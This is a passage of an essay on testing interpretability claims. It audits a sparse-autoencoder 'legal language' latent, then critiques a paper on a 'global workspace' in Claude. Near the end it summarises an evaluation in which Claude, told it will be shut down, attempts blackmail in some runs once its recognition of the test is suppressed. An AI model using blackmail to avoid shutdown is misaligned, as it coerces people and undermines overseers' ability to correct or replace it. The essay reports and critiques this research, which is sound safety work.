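| 7 to 10 | 1,000 | 48 |
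| 3 to 7 | 3,000 | 35 |
| 0 to 3 | 6,000 | 10 |

Scaling these samples up to the full bands gives an estimated 4,260 or so legal passages out of 10,000, or about 43 per cent. Among the strong activations, the share is about three quarters. Many of the others are technical standards ("the valve shall close") or the rules of games. The researcher also draws 200 legal passages without regard to the latent. The latent is strongly active on 120 of them, so it misses 40 per cent.

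A second corpus separates legal subject matter from legal style. It contains 100 passages of legal advice in everyday English, such as how much notice a landlord must give, and 100 passages from engineering standards. The latent is strongly active on 18 of the advice passages and 62 of the engineering ones, so it seems to respond to the style more than the subject.

The researcher next compares the latent with a keyword rule that flags any passage containing at least two of the words "shall", "hereby", "pursuant" and "thereof". The rule catches 58 per cent of new legal passages and wrongly flags about one in 1,000 of the others, almost exactly the same rates as the latent. However, when the researcher replaces these words with ordinary ones in 100 passages that strongly activate the latent, 30 still do. Adding the words to 100 recipes produces a strong activation in only 12. The latent therefore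 depends heavily on these words, but also on something else, perhaps sentence structure.

The researcher then randomises the language model's weights twenty times, trains a new SAE on each copy and from each SAE picks the latent that best separates legal passages from others. These latents score between 70 and 77 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The original latent, which is also the best in its own dictionary, scores 80. This is higher than all twenty (p ≈ 0.048), but the best of them is already 27 points above guessing, compared with the original's 30. Most of the original latent's success at finding legal passages therefore doesn't require a trained language model.

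For the intervention, the researcher writes 200 new openings of contract clauses. The model's next sentence contains one of the four words in 120 cases normally, in 118 with an unrelated latent of similar strength switched off, and in 84 with the "legal" latent off. On 300 multiple-choice questions about law, the model gets 213 right normally, 212 with the unrelated latent off, and 211 with the "legal" latent off. The "legal" latent affects how the model drafts contracts, but switching it off has no detectable effect on accuracy on the legal questions. It may still play a role in answering them, since other components could be compensating.

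The share of strong activations that fall on legal text has a 95 per cent interval of about 67 to 86 per cent. Legal wording drops by 17 points relative to the unrelated latent, with an interval of 10 to 24. When the researcher retrains the SAE on the original model from five other random starts, only three of the new dictionaries contain a close match to the latent, so it depends partly on the training run.

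The evidence supports a narrower claim: "In this model and SAE, strong activations of this latent occur on formal, rule-like prose. In web text, about three quarters of that prose is legal. The latent also makes words such as 'shall' more likely when the model continues a contract."

### Proposals for testing and reporting

Leavitt and Morcos focus on the hypothesis, but they don't think an interpretability method has to test it. The method can instead supply an intuition that other methods then test. They also list three assumptions behind pictures of single neurons: that the picture is typical of the neuron, that the neuron is responsible for a definite part of the network's behaviour, and that the neuron is typical of the network. The audit above tests the first two assumptions for its latent, but not the third. Leavitt and Morcos are wary of relying on new methods alone, since some studies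 that exposed flaws in saliency maps introduced replacements that later proved significantly flawed too.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as simplified models and bases a reporting routine on that view. Researchers first state which questions the explanation should answer, what kind of explanation is allowed and how they will measure error. They then report the remaining error, the uncertainty and a comparison with randomised alternatives. For the legal latent, they would state whether the questions include everyday legal advice or only formal documents, which fixes the scope of the claim before anyone sees a score.

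The paper calls beating a random network "a low bar". It points to psychology, where a series of failed replications led researchers to register their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Doing the same in interpretability would make it harder to choose a faithfulness score after seeing the results. For circuits, the paper describes the hypothesis tests that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024 as the closest existing version of the testing it recommends.

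In their 2026 paper on DNA models, Zhou, Huang and Li use clinical trials as a standard for reporting evidence. A drug company can't report only the patients who recovered; it must also report adverse events. The equivalent in genomics is to report how often a method's maps miss the binding site. Their tiered framework covers whether methods agree with one another, whether explanations are faithful to the model, and whether explanations match biology. In their benchmark, they kept one whole chromosome for testing so that no sequence from it could leak into training.

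The three proposals are compatible, but they would catch different faults. Reporting failures reveals whether examples were cherry-picked, which a test against random networks might miss. But even a complete record of failures doesn't show whether a random network would have done as well.

### What the controls cost

Many of the audit's controls take little computation. The keyword rule doesn't need a neural network, and the lower activation bands come from numbers the researcher has already recorded. Testing on a second corpus takes one forward pass (a single run of the network) per passage. If the outcome is a single predicted word, switching off the latent takes one extra pass per prompt, and switching off the unrelated latent takes another.

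Comparing against random networks takes little compute when the method has nothing to train, as with a saliency map. A probe has to be retrained on each random network, which is usually quick, but using twenty random networks for an SAE means training twenty new SAEs. A researcher with enough compute for only one new SAE should still train it and report the comparison without a p-value, because the smallest possible p-value with one random network is 1/2. Removing pixels and retraining, as Hooker and colleagues did, takes 25 new networks for each method and dataset. Studies with human subjects require recruiting and paying participants, and including a condition in which people see no explanation.

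It makes sense to start with the controls that take the least work. In the audit, the keyword rule and the second corpus cast doubt on "legal language" before the researcher trained anything.

### A global workspace in Claude?

The same checks apply to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which studied several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Global workspace theory holds that most processing in the brain is unconscious, and that information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" makes it available to many processes at once. The paper claims that language models have something that works similarly, but takes no position on whether they have experiences.

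The method, called the Jacobian lens, computes an average for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at word position t, and h_final,t′ is the list near the end of the network at the same or a later position. The average covers 1,000 text sequences. The average and the model's output layer together give every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Pushing the activations along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at that position or a later one. The J-space is the set of combinations of a few such directions, typically up to 25.

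In one test, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When the researchers swap the "spider" and "ant" directions, it answers 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step like this, such swaps produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A stronger test used 90 such questions. Without using the lens, the researchers averaged activations to represent each unspoken concept, then split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the part outside did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant J-space directions fixed. The lens's construction doesn't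 guarantee this result, because the lens selects the "spider" direction for its effect on the word "spider", not on the answer 8. A similar gap for naming a concept aloud, 59 per cent against 5, is less surprising because the lens selects directions by their effect on words.

| Check | What the paper reports | What is missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Typical examples | Success rates that include failures | No count of how often the lens's output makes no sense |
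| Other models | Three sizes of Claude | All from one developer |
| Untrained network | A base model, before its training as an assistant | No network with random weights in the main experiments |
| Simpler rivals | Two older lenses, which recovered known unspoken steps less often | One of them came close on two of six sets of prompts |
| Intervention controls | Random directions, random attention heads and changes of equal size | None of these for the blackmail result |
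| Uncertainty | 95 per cent intervals for many comparisons | Only 8 and 11 passages in two key tests |

This is more than most earlier studies in the field reported, but some conclusions have weaker support than others. To test whether many processes can use the same direction, the researchers swapped concepts in sixteen kinds of question. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, none of the 48 with numbers, and 34 of the remaining 96. In its public summary, Anthropic illustrates this property with France's capital, currency and continent, an example from the category that worked best.

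The case for broadcasting also relies on evidence from the network's weights. In the middle layers, the next block of neurons amplifies lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. But the lens picks out directions with a large effect on the output, and amplification by the next block can produce such an effect. Repeating the comparison in an untrained network would show how much of the result follows from the method. Gurnee and colleagues also say they don't know when in training the structure appears. Computing the lens for an untrained network and a few early checkpoints should be feasible, since ten text sequences were enough for it to outperform the alternatives.

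In the blackmail experiment, Claude learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed 28 directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". They concluded that recognising the test had helped prevent blackmail. However, they chose the words from the lens's output on the same six prompts, and mainly compared the results with runs where nothing was removed. Removing 28 unrelated directions would show whether general damage to the model has the same effect.

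A fair test of the claim that the J-space serves flexible reasoning but not automatic processing would have to classify tasks as flexible or automatic before checking whether they need the J-space. The researchers concede that they can't predict which tasks will need it. The paper also suggests that independence from the J-space could define "automatic" in a language model, but then no experiment could refute the claim. The best evidence comes from eight passages. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model named Victor Hugo as an author in the passage's language but went on writing in Spanish.

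Anthropic's summary says that the J-space is not involved in recalling simple facts, and that without it Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position reduced accuracy on multi-step questions, to near zero in the most severe version. But it also lowered scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on mathematics problems held up much better when the model could write out its steps.

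Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), written at Anthropic's invitation. In their first draft, they objected that the paper had not shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The original researchers then added a test with inputs that blended two countries. From about a third of the way through the network, the activations settled on one country or the other. The part of the activations outside the J-space did too, only slightly less sharply, so the test is weak evidence that ignition is special to the J-space.

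Another invited commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which makes those findings less likely to be specific to Claude.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title: "In several Claude models, directions tied to single words make up a small part of the activations. But changing them often changes the answer to a question with an unspoken step, and does so more often than changing the rest of the concept's representation."
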